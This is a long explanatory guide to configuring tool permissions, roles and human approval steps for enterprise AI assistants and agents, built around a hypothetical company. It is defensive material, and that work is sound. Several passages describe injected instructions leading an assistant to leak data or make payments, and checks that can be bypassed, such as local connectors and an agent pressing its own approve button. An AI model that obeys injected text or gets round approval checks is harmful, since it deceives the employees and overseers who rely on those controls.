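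Builders can add their own limits, called action constraints. The builder describes a restriction in ordinary language and reviews the rule that ChatGPT generates from it. For example, a rule might let the agent read only one named document. Action constraints restrict what the agent requests but don't filter what comes back. In OpenAI's example, a rule against searching e-mail for the word "confidential" would still let a different search return a message containing that word. Similarly, the leave agent could still retrieve salaries under a ban on searching for "salary", but not under a rule that permits only the leave document.

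An agent-owned account is riskiest when the builder connects a personal login, because everyone who can use the agent may then be able to read data and take actions as the builder. OpenAI recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. It also lets administrators decide which roles may publish agents with shared connections, a permission few people need.

An agent that works in a Slack channel must use shared connections for all its apps, because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. If the builder sets the agent to answer every message in the channel, anyone there may be able to act through those connections. Access would then depend on the channel's membership, which nobody may be checking, instead of the administrator's list of groups. OpenAI advises using a trusted channel that contains only company employees.

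Permission to edit an agent matters as much as permission to run it. An owner can give a whole group "Can edit" access, which lets members rewrite the instructions, configure supported apps and publish a new version. If the agent has access to payments, the group can in effect decide what the payments are for.

### How long a change takes

Changing a group or role doesn't immediately change what every assistant can do.

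| Change | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT role | Up to 5 minutes |
| Claude role | Up to 15 minutes, and the employee may need to refresh the browser |
| Audience of a tool in Glean | Immediate once saved |
| Membership of a directory group used by Glean | Near real time, or up to three hours with some connections |
| Tools hidden in Nue | The employee's next session |

The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. This figure and the Claude one both describe role changes inside the product, so any time the directory takes to pass on a transfer is presumably extra. In Glean, the delay depends on the standard that links it to the directory. Changes arrive almost at once through SAML or SCIM but can take up to three hours through OIDC. An administrator can also start a sync by hand.

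A three-hour delay hardly matters when Dana joins Sales and waits for a tool, but if Omar leaves Finance after a dispute at two o'clock, his assistant may still have "issue payment" at five. The administrator should remove his rights in the accounting system first, because that system checks every call made under his login, whatever is on the assistant's list. If an agent makes the payments under a service account, removing Omar's own rights won't stop them, and someone must also take away his access to the agent or its credential. Glean doesn't let administrators clear a colleague's stored tool credentials from its console, which is another reason to start with the connected service.

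When a company first introduces limits, Anthropic advises creating the roles before switching on any features, so that the restrictions are ready when the features become available.

### What rules on the server miss

Anthropic enforces connector permissions on its own servers, so they apply to Claude on the web, on phones and in its coding tool. They don't apply to connectors that an employee runs locally. If Omar installs an MCP server on his laptop and gives it his accounting login, the calls go directly from the laptop to the accounting system, bypassing Anthropic's permission check. The accounting system's own permissions still apply. To prevent the installation, the company needs control over the laptop, for example through software that manages which programs and settings its computers may use.

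OpenAI has a similar boundary between products. The rules for custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT don't directly apply to Codex, its coding agent, when a developer runs it from a command line or inside a code editor. OpenAI says administrators have to set a separate policy for Codex, which can restrict the MCP servers that users may enable. Without that policy, developers can still use a tool in Codex that their company has blocked in ChatGPT.

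A limit can also miss people whom it appears to cover. Claude's custom roles affect only members whose account role is set to "Custom". Everyone else sees all the connectors that the organisation has enabled, subject to the company-wide rule for each tool. If the company's directory also controls account roles, the next full sync can return a member from "Custom" to an ordinary role, unless the member's directory group maps to "Custom". Dana could then regain a connector without anyone having decided to give it to her. (How several roles combine for one person is a separate question.)

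### Whether fewer tools make a better assistant

Hiding tools has benefits besides security. Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input, and a long list makes the model more likely to pick the wrong tool. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the short pieces of text in which model providers measure use) before the model had read any request.

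Most measurements show that accuracy falls as the list of tools grows. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models on 500 requests each and found that they chose the right tool about ten percentage points less often from 100 tools than from 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *MCP-Universe* (2025) connected servers unrelated to the task, bringing the total to 94 tools. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on navigation tasks fell from 22.22% to 11.11%, while GPT-4.1's success rate on financial analysis fell only from 40% to 35%. These models are old, and newer ones may cope better.

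Newer results are mixed. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work, found that an assistant with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than one with six general-purpose tools and used 19% more tokens. The score didn't fall steadily as tools were added, and *EarthVerse* attributes the decline to tools that offered nearly the same analysis under different assumptions. This suggests removing overlapping tools before worrying about the total number. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a recent Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, though ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. Its token use almost doubled with 200 tools, and the descriptions of 2,000 tools didn't fit into its input.

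None of this is a reason for the hypothetical company to hide any of its eight tools. A company with a hundred or more tools should expect shorter lists to lower its costs, and perhaps to help the assistant choose tools better.

Cutting the list too far can also make the assistant less effective. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested an assistant that searches for suitable tools, and its success rate fell from 78.95% to 64.21% when the search returned one tool instead of five. With 200 tools, the search step in *Beyond Plain MCP* had a recall of only 0.65, so it missed about a third of the tools it should have found. A list based on departments doesn't depend on search accuracy, but it fails whenever someone's work crosses departments, such as when a salesperson covers for a colleague in Purchasing.

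### What employees lose when a tool disappears

An employee can't ask for a tool they have never heard of. If Glean hides the customer database from a new member of the support team and then ignores her request to use it, she may conclude that the assistant can't do the task. Claude's grey entry shows her that the tool exists and whom to ask. ChatGPT can also keep a restricted plugin in its directory, labeled "Disabled by admin".

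Such messages lead to support requests, and administrators may have to search for the cause. Claude, for example, shows the same message whether a company-wide rule or the employee's role blocked the tool, so the administrator has to check both. Granting too much access is often the quickest way to close a request. Glean warns administrators not to make someone an administrator or tool creator just because they can't find a tool while building an agent.

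For most tools, it is best to hide the tool from the model but show it greyed out to the employee, with a link for requesting access. This keeps the model's tool list short and still lets the employee see what the company offers. Hiding the tool from the employee too makes sense when its name would reveal something confidential, as with a connector for a planned merger.

Employees who don't get a tool at work may turn to a personal assistant account. Vendors' documentation describes controls against this but doesn't report how often it happens or whether hiding tools makes it more common, so an administrator can only watch for it within their own company. At a company's request, OpenAI can stop people from connecting accounts under the company's e-mail domain to ChatGPT outside workspaces the company has approved. The restriction covers 29 named apps, including Gmail, SharePoint and Slack,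 and leaves existing connections in place. It can't stop Dana from copying a customer's details into a personal chat, which she is more likely to do if the approved assistant can't help her and doesn't explain why.

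## Working out what one employee may do

Dana's two groups, Everyone and Sales, can each give her a role with its own mode for "send e-mail". The company may also have set a mode for the whole organisation, and Dana may have chosen one for herself. The software combines these into a single mode, which is her effective permission. Products combine them differently, so with the same settings her assistant may be able to send a message in one product but not in another.

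### Role-based access control

The usual starting point is role-based access control (RBAC), in which people receive permissions through roles instead of one by one. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits the first formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built a fuller framework from four elements:

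- A user is a person, such as Dana.
- A role is a job function and the authority that goes with it, such as "salesperson".
- A permission is approval to do something to particular data or equipment, such as changing a customer record.
- A session is a period of work in which a user switches on some or all of their roles.

The administrator keeps one list of who holds each role and another of the permissions each role contains. During a session, the user has every permission that belongs to at least one active role (the union of the roles' permissions). If Dana's Everyone role contains "search files" and her Sales role contains "update customer record", she can do both.

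Permissions in this model can allow actions but not forbid them. If one of an employee's roles lacks permission to delete records, the employee can still have that permission through another role. Sandhu and colleagues treat prohibitions as constraints, which are rules about the combinations an administrator may set up. A constraint might forbid anyone to hold two particular roles, or allow only one head of department. The framework also includes role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one. A "Finance manager" role could inherit everything in "Finance clerk", so the administrator would enter the shared permissions only once.

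*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) gives vendors and buyers a common definition of RBAC. It requires every RBAC system to let people use several roles at once, but makes hierarchies and constraints optional. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise RBAC without offering any way to prevent one person from combining two roles.

Sandhu and colleagues suggest that finding out what a role permits should be about as easy as finding out who holds it. When each tool has its own audience setting, as in Glean, an administrator can quickly list the members of Finance but has to check every tool's audience to learn what Finance can do. Claude avoids this problem by keeping permissions in custom roles and assigning those roles to groups.

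### Where "ask" fits

The classic model either permits an action or denies it, with no option to ask for approval first. Sandhu and colleagues also leave out sequences of steps, such as the stages a purchase request passes through before it becomes an order. They suggest building controls for such sequences on top of roles, and an approval step is one such control.

The three modes can be ordered from strictest to loosest as block, ask, allow. Combining roles by union takes the loosest mode that any role gives (the maximum), and applying a limit takes the stricter of two modes (the minimum). If the only modes were block and allow, these rules would give the classic result that an employee has access when at least one role allows it and no limit blocks it.

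The "ask" setting falls between "allow" and "block" only if someone can answer the prompt. According to Kindo's *Tool Action Access Controls*, Kindo can't show a prompt when an outside program reaches the tools on its agent platform through MCP, so it hides tools whose organisation setting is "ask" and refuses calls to them, which in effect blocks them. An administrator who plans to run agents at night should find out whether their product does the same.

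### Claude takes the strictest layer

Anthropic describes a series of layers for each connector tool in Claude. Claude takes the loosest mode among the employee's roles, compares it with the organisation limit and keeps the stricter of the two. The employee can then tighten the result but not loosen it. As a formula:

**effective permission = min(organisation limit, max over the employee's roles, employee's own setting)**

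Suppose the hypothetical company uses Claude and enters its default modes as organisation limits. These are some possible results for Dana:

| Tool | Organisation limit | Everyone role | Sales role | Dana's own setting | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Send e-mail | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Open support ticket | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
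| Delete customer record | Block | Block | Allow | No choice | Block |
| Issue payment | Ask | Block | Block | No choice | Block |

Dana still has access to "search files" despite the block in her Sales role, because the Everyone role allows it. For "send e-mail", Claude removes "Always allow" from her menu, since her own setting can't exceed the limit. The company's limit permits payments with approval, but a limit doesn't grant access to a tool. Dana can't use the payment tool because neither of her roles gives it to her.

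Using the default modes as limits also prevents any group from having a looser mode than the default. Suppose the company wants customer service to update records without prompts while Sales still needs approval. The organisation limit must then be "allow", and the Sales role must be set to "ask". Dana's prompts now depend only on her roles, and they will disappear if she joins any group whose role allows the tool.

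Claude's default settings make this kind of accident more likely. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, every existing custom role starts at "Always allow" for all connectors when a company first gets connector permissions. If an administrator tightens the Sales role but forgets the Everyone role, Dana's access stays the same.

New roles start at "Needs approval" for every connector. This causes a problem with Anthropic's recommended structure of a base role for all staff plus small roles that each add a feature. Suppose both of Dana's roles block the accounting connector, and the administrator creates another role just to give her Cowork, Claude's product for longer office tasks. If the administrator leaves the new role's connector settings unchanged, Dana's accounting tools go from "block" to "ask", except where the organisation limit blocks them.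 The role editor warns when roles disagree about a connector, but setting all connectors to "Blocked" in any role that exists only to add a feature is safer.

Some products within Claude add another layer of permissions, and the strictest layer still applies. In Cowork, a company-wide setting that is off by default makes employees approve write tools for each task, even when every other layer is set to "allow". In Claude Code, the coding tool, the company's managed settings also limit what an employee may do. Unlike other role settings, a restriction on the mobile apps applies if any one of an employee's roles includes it.

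Source permissions are still checked separately. The formula can't include them because they apply to individual files and records, while a mode applies to the whole tool.

### ChatGPT starts from a default that roles can replace

In ChatGPT, the workspace setting for a feature is a baseline. Each custom role can set most features to "On", "Off" or "Default", which copies the workspace setting. A member has the feature if at least one of their roles grants it, so one role's "On" overrides both another role's "Off" and a workspace baseline of off. In Claude, by contrast, an organisation limit of "block" would override any role that grants the feature.

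"Default" counts as a grant whenever the workspace setting is on. Suppose web search is on for the workspace and the Everyone role uses "Default". If the administrator gives Dana a second role with web search off, she can still search because her Everyone role inherits the workspace setting. To remove web search through ordinary roles, the administrator would have to set it to "Off" in all her roles.

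The rules for apps are less clear than those for features. OpenAI says that members can use plugins enabled for both their workspace and their role, and that either setting may cause a "Disabled by admin" label. It would be wise to test whether a role can restore an app that the workspace has turned off.

ChatGPT's roles also don't determine when it asks for approval, because its approval levels apply to the workspace or to an app. In Claude, a company can require Sales to confirm changes to customer records while letting the customer service team work without prompts. ChatGPT's standard approval levels don't allow this.

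### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is the exception to ChatGPT's additive rule. An administrator creates a role, marks it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. The role's restrictions apply even when another role grants the capability they block, and the only way to restore access is to remove the person from the Lockdown Mode role.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving after a prompt injection has succeeded. It limits web browsing to cached pages and disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads for data analysis (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). The browsing limit helps with the web search that sends Alder Foods' prices out in its search terms, because searching cached pages needs no live request to an outside site. Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and lead it to a wrong answer.

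Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable the apps in a company's workspace. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that some critical work depends on apps, so administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. If "send e-mail" remains available, an injected instruction can still use it to send data out. OpenAI advises against any write action whose effects an attacker might see, even in a trusted app. Sending e-mail to outside addresses is clearly such an action. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, so developers need separate limits there.

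### GitLab lets a project tighten but not loosen

GitLab's "groups" are collections of software projects, not of employees, so its rules depend on which project the work is in. For each tool, GitLab uses the project's rule if there is one, otherwise the group's rule, and otherwise the default. A project's rule must be at least as strict as the group's. If the group requires approval for running commands, a project can keep that requirement or block the tool, but it can't let commands run without approval. The group's rule can be looser than GitLab's default, so the protection depends on what the group's owner chooses.

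This design makes delegation safer. GitLab lets a project's maintainers set the project's rules, but only an owner of the top-level group can set the group's rules. A careless maintainer can inconvenience colleagues with extra prompts or missing tools but can't give an agent more freedom than the owner intended. In a system that applies an employee's loosest role, anyone who can edit a role can widen access for everyone who holds it.

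By default, GitLab doesn't yet apply administrators' tool rules for local sessions, which developers start from a command line or code editor. In GitLab's bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, an administrator had allowed commands in local sessions, but users still received prompts. GitLab has written a fix but left it off by default. Until someone turns it on, local sessions follow the rules for web sessions, so a stricter local rule has no effect either. The description of the fix, GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, also lists a known "fail-open", meaning that if an error occurs while the system is working out the rules, it doesn't enforce them.

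Other products work partly like Claude or ChatGPT. Merge's *Managing tool access* describes an additive system, where "No tools" in one tier never removes what another tier grants. Kindo also applies the most permissive setting among a user's groups, but its documentation is inconsistent about the company-wide setting. According to one passage, a group can grant a tool that the organisation's default denies. According to another, tools disabled for the organisation stay blocked regardless of group. The passages may refer to different settings, so both settings are worth testing.

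### One employee in two departments

Priya is moving from Purchasing to Finance and belongs to both groups for a month while she hands over her work. Suppose Purchasing has persuaded the administrator to switch "change supplier bank details" from blocked to "ask" in Purchasing's role. Finance's role has "issue payment", also on "ask". The union of the two roles gives Priya's assistant both tools.

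1. An e-mail that appears to come from Norwood Packaging, a supplier, gives a new account number and attaches an overdue invoice.
2. Priya asks her assistant to deal with it.
3. The assistant proposes the new account number. It matches the e-mail, so she approves.
4. The assistant proposes the payment. The supplier's name and the amount are correct, so she approves again.

The money goes to a fraudster, and only Priya has looked at either step. If she were dishonest, she could do the same thing deliberately.

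Companies guard against this with separation of duties, which divides a sensitive process so that no single person can complete it. Ferraiolo and colleagues write that its purpose is to ensure that fraud and major errors require several people to collude. Sandhu and colleagues give purchasing manager and accounts payable manager as an example of two roles that one person shouldn't hold.

The classic remedy is an exclusion constraint. The proposed NIST standard defines it as a set of roles and a number *n*, where nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. For this company, the set would be Purchasing and Finance, and *n* would be 2. The constraint would block Priya's access, but it would also block her handover, most of which has nothing to do with bank accounts. The constraint also fails if one person has two user accounts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to custom roles don't describe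 how to set one, so the company would probably have to enforce it in the staff directory.

A more flexible version, dynamic separation of duty, lets Priya hold both roles but not use them in the same session. That requires a product in which she can switch a role off, but Claude and ChatGPT combine all her roles automatically. Even then, she could change the account number as a buyer in one session and pay the invoice as a finance clerk in another.

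Splitting the group is more precise, because the conflict is between two tools, not two departments. The company can take "change supplier bank details" out of the Purchasing role and give it to a new group of two people who never issue payments. Priya can then belong to both departments. Someone must still keep Finance staff out of the new group, but checking two memberships is easier than checking a whole department. The company also has one more group to maintain.

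An organisation limit of "ask" guarantees that Priya sees both calls, whatever her roles allow, so it helps against calls she never requested. But it doesn't separate duties, because Priya approves both steps, and she is the person the fraudster has deceived.

Requiring a second approver addresses the problem directly, because someone other than Priya has to accept the new account number or the payment. This works even if the group memberships are badly maintained. "Needs approval" in Claude doesn't add a second approver, since the employee using the assistant confirms the tool call.

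Blocking the bank-details tool is still the best choice for this company. If Purchasing can't work without it, the company should split the group and require a second approver in the accounting system. That requirement also covers changes Priya makes by hand, which no setting in the assistant can prevent.

### Limits of roles

**Adding a role never removes access.** Suppose a company's temporary staff are in a group called Contractors, whose role blocks "send e-mail". They can still send it because they also belong to Everyone, whose role allows it. To stop them, the administrator has to either take them out of Everyone, or remove the tool from Everyone's role and grant it to each group of permanent staff. It is therefore best to include few tools in Everyone's role.

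Exceptions also increase the number of groups. If each employee belongs to exactly one tier, as in one pattern Anthropic describes, covering every combination of five optional tools takes up to 32 tiers, while five additive roles would be enough. But additive roles can't express "everything Sales has, except e-mail", so each such exception needs a new version of an existing role. *LLMAC* (2026) lists this "role explosion" among the main weaknesses of RBAC. Merge handles some exceptions without changing groups, by letting an employee request a single tool and an administrator approve it until a set date. For Priya's month of handover, an expiring grant would be safer than a group membership that somebody has to remember to end.

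People who edit roles may be able to extend their own access. In Claude, anyone with the "Can manage" level for identity and access can change the definition of their own role, even giving it all of an owner's administrative permissions. In ChatGPT, only workspace owners can create and assign roles, but an owner can let a group's managers edit the roles assigned to that group. If several groups share a role, one manager's edit affects all of them.

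Sandhu and colleagues recommend keeping administrative roles separate from ordinary ones. A company can go further and make them mutually exclusive, so that security staff can manage permissions but not use them. A company can approximate this in Claude with a role that includes administrative permissions but none of the assistant's features. But an administrator who can edit that role can also add the features, so the separation depends on someone else checking changes to the role.

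Finally, a role grants the same tools whatever the employee is trying to do. Omar's Finance role lets his assistant use "issue payment" for an invoice of €40 or €400,000. His assistant also has the tool while it summarises a newsletter, when only an injected instruction could lead it to pay anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover much more than the list of visible tools: whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and how much authority an agent passes to a helper.

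### Rules about attributes

Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the user, the object and the circumstances. In the notation of *LMN* (2025), a rule consists of an operation and a condition on each of these three, all of which must hold. A rule that applies to Omar might allow members of Finance to make payments of up to €5,000 during working hours to suppliers already in the accounting system. The system could require approval for larger payments or refuse them.

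In *AgentGuard*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an assistant's tool calls. A control server receives every call before it runs and then allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review, which corresponds to the three modes. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session's history. For example, a rule could stop a payment to Norwood Packaging if the assistant had changed that supplier's account earlier in the session. The rule might miss a payment made in a later session, so the accounting system is still a better place for it. Luo and colleagues describe how the software works but don't measure how many harmful calls it stops.

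The drawback is that the rules take work to write and maintain. *LLMAC* names complexity as the main weakness of attribute-based control, especially in varied environments. For the hypothetical company, a payment cap and a list of approved e-mail domains would be worth the work, but a rule for every argument of every tool probably wouldn't be.

### Permissions for one task

Task-based access control gives an agent the permissions its current task needs and withdraws them afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines these permissions as a set of pairs, each made up of a tool and an operation on it. Dana's request to find the Alder Foods terms and send them to the buyer would produce two pairs, one for searching the document store and one for sending an e-mail. The agent could not use "Update customer record"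 until another task required it.

Roles are still useful in this scheme. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes that a role set the upper limit on access and the task narrow it, which adds one more term to the minimum in Claude's formula. However, it is hard to infer what a task needs when the only description is a sentence the employee typed.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could identify the permissions a request needs. Noyan trained the model on 500 requests from six departments of a fictional company and tested it on another 100. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. To measure exposure, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and compared the result with an agent that always had all 15.

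Limiting each department to its role's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the task model raised this to 84.4%. The gap suggests that most of an agent's standing access is unrelated to its current task. But removing permissions that the task needed also raises the score, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

The task model did refuse too much, withholding at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test requests. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, for comparison. It withheld a necessary permission in 11% of requests but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, against 23% for the task model. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a model for real use must withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of requests, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted had to be needed. Neither model met both conditions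 at any setting. An attacker who can alter the task description can also make the task model grant more than it should.

Noyan also tested fixed bans on combinations of permissions, which resemble an exclusion constraint. The bans added no measurable benefit while the task model was working. Without the task model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and should apply while the agent is working. This supports stopping Priya's payment when the supplier's account has just changed, instead of forbidding her to hold both tools.

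One independent researcher got these results using invented requests, so a real company's figures could be quite different. If the 21% held, about one task in five would fail or prompt the employee for extra permission. A company that adopted task-based permissions to narrow its agents' access would then add to the prompts its employees already have to read.

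## Designing the approval step

The hypothetical company has set three of its tools to "ask" mode: "send e-mail", "update customer record" and "issue payment". That mode only requires a person to approve each call. The company still has to decide who that person is, what they see, how long their answer stays valid and what happens if they never reply. Most makers of agents face the same decisions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 prompted people to approve actions while the agent was running.

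### From the proposed call to the result

Omar asks his assistant to pay an overdue invoice from Norwood Packaging. The company wants a second person in Finance to check every payment, and today that is Lena.

1. Software between the model and the accounting connector intercepts the call. It first makes the checks that need no person. If Omar's assistant may not use the tool, the software refuses the call without bothering Lena.
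2. The software stores the call with its exact arguments (the payee and the amount), and notes who asked for it and which assistant proposed it.
3. It looks up who may approve this kind of call and notifies Lena.
4. It shows her the request, taking every value from the stored call.
5. It records her answer, with her name, the time and what the screen showed.
6. If she approved, it checks that nothing relevant has changed, for example that Omar still works in Finance and the invoice is still unpaid.
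7. It runs the stored call once.
8. It gives the model the accounting system's result or, if Lena said no, her rejection and the reason.

Permit sells a gateway that sits between assistants and MCP servers, and its guide *Require human approval for agent tool calls* describes much the same order. Permission checks come first, and a call that fails them never reaches an approver. The gateway then checks the approval rules and, if one applies, holds the call while an approver reviews its exact arguments. The assistant waits as it would for a slow tool, so the company doesn't have to change it.

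Holding a call open suits waits of a few minutes. For longer waits, the software has to save the paused work. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a developer system that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. When the model has written a small program that calls several tools, the software restarts that program after approval. It takes the results of finished calls from a log and runs only the approved call and whatever follows it. Without the log, an agent that had sent two e-mails before the pause could send them again.

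### Why an approval covers one exact call

Suppose Lena approves a payment of €4,200 to Norwood Packaging, and the software then prompts the model to proceed. The model writes the call again, but with €42,000 or a supplier with a similar name. Lena's approval does little to prevent this unless the software runs the stored call she approved. In the access-request system that Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, the service that makes the change reads the approved details from the stored record and ignores the agent's output. If the agent requests a different dashboard or a higher level of access, the employee has to confirm again.

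Even when a person approves a call's exact arguments, such as "attach terms.pdf", someone may edit the file before it is sent. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol published a draft extension to MCP that sends a file's name, type and size in the tool call and its contents separately. The call can also include a digest, a short code computed from the contents. Software that stored the digest with the approval could detect a later change to the file.

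An approval should also expire. Lena approves the payment based on what is true at the time, and by next week Omar may have paid the invoice by hand. The designer has to set two time limits, one for Lena to answer and one for the agent to use her approval. Permit's gateway runs the call as soon as someone approves it, so only the first limit matters there. In Vuppala's design, the employee's confirmation lapses if the agent doesn't use it.

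It is hard to ensure that a call runs only once, because if the accounting system makes the payment but its reply gets lost, the assistant's software can't tell whether to try again. Vuppala proposes that the receiving system recognise an identical retry and return the original tracking number without creating a second request. When an MCP server pauses a call to ask for confirmation, the client continues by sending the call again. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports that guidance from the US National Security Agency in May 2026 warned that MCP doesn't itself ensure that a repeated call has no further effect. The company should therefore check that its accounting system rejects a second payment with the same reference.

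The approval step has to run in software outside the model. If an administrator only writes "always ask before paying" in the assistant's instructions, the model may overlook that sentence, or an injected instruction may contradict it. Wang and colleagues point out that the company would then depend on the same model that the attacker may have influenced. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the approval check into the software that runs the agent, because a check that each application adds for itself is easy to leave out.

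The assistant must also be unable to approve its own requests. An assistant that can operate a web browser might be able to press the "approve" button on a page where Lena is signed in. For risky requests, Vuppala recommends requiring something an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential that a person unlocks on their own device). When Permit's gateway asks an employee to approve a call, the employee must have signed in within a set period, 15 minutes by default, and must use a passkey for each decision if they have one.

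### Who should approve

Only Dana knows which of Alder Foods' two buyers she meant. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't always work this out, because what the user typed often lacks the necessary context. But Dana can't give herself authority, so her approval doesn't protect against a request she shouldn't have made.

A manager or an administrator can judge whether the action is allowed but may not know what Dana meant, and she has to wait for their answer. A colleague in the same department often has some of the context they lack. Lena, for example, wasn't part of Omar's conversation, but she can compare the payment with the invoice.

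| Approver | Can judge well | Often can't judge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who asked | Whether the call matches the request | Whether the request should have been made | Seconds, if present |
| Colleague with the same expertise | Whether the details are right | What the employee had in mind | Minutes to hours |
| Manager | Whether the employee may do this | Technical details, and what the employee had in mind | Hours to days |
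| Administrator | Whether the call fits company rules | The business reason for it | Depends on who is on duty |

(The delays are rough guesses, as none of the vendors publishes measurements.)

Some products can find the approver automatically. Serval's *Introducing Manager and Multi-step Approvals* (2025) announced a feature that looks up the requester's manager in the staff directory. The feature can also send a request through several stages. For example, a request to reset an employee's login protection can go to a manager and then to the security team.

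Permit's gateway requires at most one approval per call. Administrators can require approval for a tool, and employees can separately choose to require their own approval for any change their agent makes. If both rules apply, the request goes only to the administrators. They could approve an email that is allowed but addressed to the wrong buyer, because nobody asked the employee to check it. If a company needs to confirm both that the employee intended an action and that the action is authorized, it needs two approval stages.

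It also needs to make sure the two approvers are different people. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers rejects a second approval from the same person, but it doesn't check whether an approver also made the request. A company that copied the code for payments would have to add that check, or Omar could give one of the two approvals for his own payment.

In the hypothetical company, the employee who made the request should approve e-mails and changes to customer records. Another member of Finance should approve payments. Sending every e-mail to a manager for approval would add hours to ordinary work, and the manager would be worse than the employee at spotting a wrong recipient.

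Approvers also need to know that a request exists. Permit's gateway doesn't notify administrators by e-mail or Slack unless someone has set up the addresses, so requests can expire before anyone sees them. In an example from Cloudflare, the approver gets a reminder after four hours, and the request goes to a manager after 24. Escalation keeps the work going, but the second approver may know less about it than the first, so the request has to make sense to someone unfamiliar with the task.

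### When nobody is there to answer

Agents can also run at night or on a schedule, when no one may be available to approve a call. If a call needs approval, the software can queue it until someone arrives, block it and let the agent carry on, or stop the whole run.

Queuing suits payments because Lena can approve them in the morning, provided the software repeats its checks before it pays. The queue needs to hold requests until approvers are at work. Permit's gateway gives approvers five minutes to answer, and they can extend a request to at most an hour in total by pressing a button during its last minute. If nobody answers, the gateway rejects the call, so a payment proposed at two in the morning would fail instead of waiting until nine. By default, the gateway also refuses new requests once 50 are pending, a limit that a large overnight job could easily reach.

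Blocking one tool call works when the remaining steps don't depend on that call. For example, if an agent prepares a weekly sales summary and the software blocks it from e-mailing the summary, the summary is still available.

Stopping is safer when later steps assume the earlier one succeeded. An agent might update a customer's delivery address and then open a ticket telling the warehouse to ship to it. If the software blocks only the update, the agent still opens the ticket and the warehouse ships to the old address. No prompt would catch this, because "open support ticket" is set to allow.

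Some products let administrators exempt trusted agents, such as scheduled jobs, from approval. In Permit's gateway, exempt agents bypass a server's approval rules but still go through the permission checks. By default, the exemption covers everyone in the company who connects with the agent's identifier, and Permit warns that this includes anyone who has copied the identifier into their own program. Administrators can prevent this by limiting the exemption to named people. An exemption is reasonable for a job that can only make tolerable calls, such as adding notes to customer records, but for a job that makes payments, it would remove the only human check.

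Under the draft MCP extension for files, the application gets the user's approval before sending a file. When no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the application sends it, so the company has to write that policy before the first unattended run.

### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover one call, every call to a tool during one task, or every future call. Broader approvals mean fewer prompts, but the user no longer checks the exact arguments of each call. If Dana sees one message and approves "send e-mail" for the whole task, the assistant can send other messages during that task without showing them to her.

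In Mistral AI's assistant, Work, "Continue" approves one action and "Always allow" covers a function for the rest of the session. But Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* also describes a switch labelled "Always allow" on each connector's settings page. Employees are meant to review this switch periodically, so it appears to last beyond the session. An employee could easily confuse the two. In Anthropic's browser extension, an employee can approve one action or all future actions on one website, according to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. The second option is still broad, because a single website can offer many different actions.

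While Claude Cowork's company-wide setting for write tools is off, an approval lasts for one task at most, and "Allow for all tasks" is greyed out. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* adds that Cowork then ignores any lasting approval an employee saved earlier. However, Anthropic's training material says that the employee confirms *each write*, which would be stricter. An administrator can check which is correct by asking Cowork to send two test messages in one task and counting the prompts. The test is worth repeating in Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, which employees can select unless an owner has removed it.

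The setting exempts read-only tools only if the connector labels them as read-only. Most connectors that companies build themselves have no labels, so employees get prompts even for lookups. Adding accurate labels to these connectors is a better fix than turning the setting on, which would also let employees give lasting approval to writes.

ChatGPT doesn't offer members of managed workspaces a lasting "Always allow" option when it asks them to approve an app's action. OpenAI also withholds the option for connections that are available automatically and for actions that need extra safety review. Employees therefore can't turn off all prompts with one click, but an administrator may still have allowed all actions for a particular app.

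| Approval lasts for | What the employee has accepted | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| One call | One tool with the arguments shown | E-mails to outsiders, payments |
| One task | One tool with any arguments until the task ends | Correcting a batch of customer records |
| Always | One tool with any arguments in any task | Reads and private drafts |

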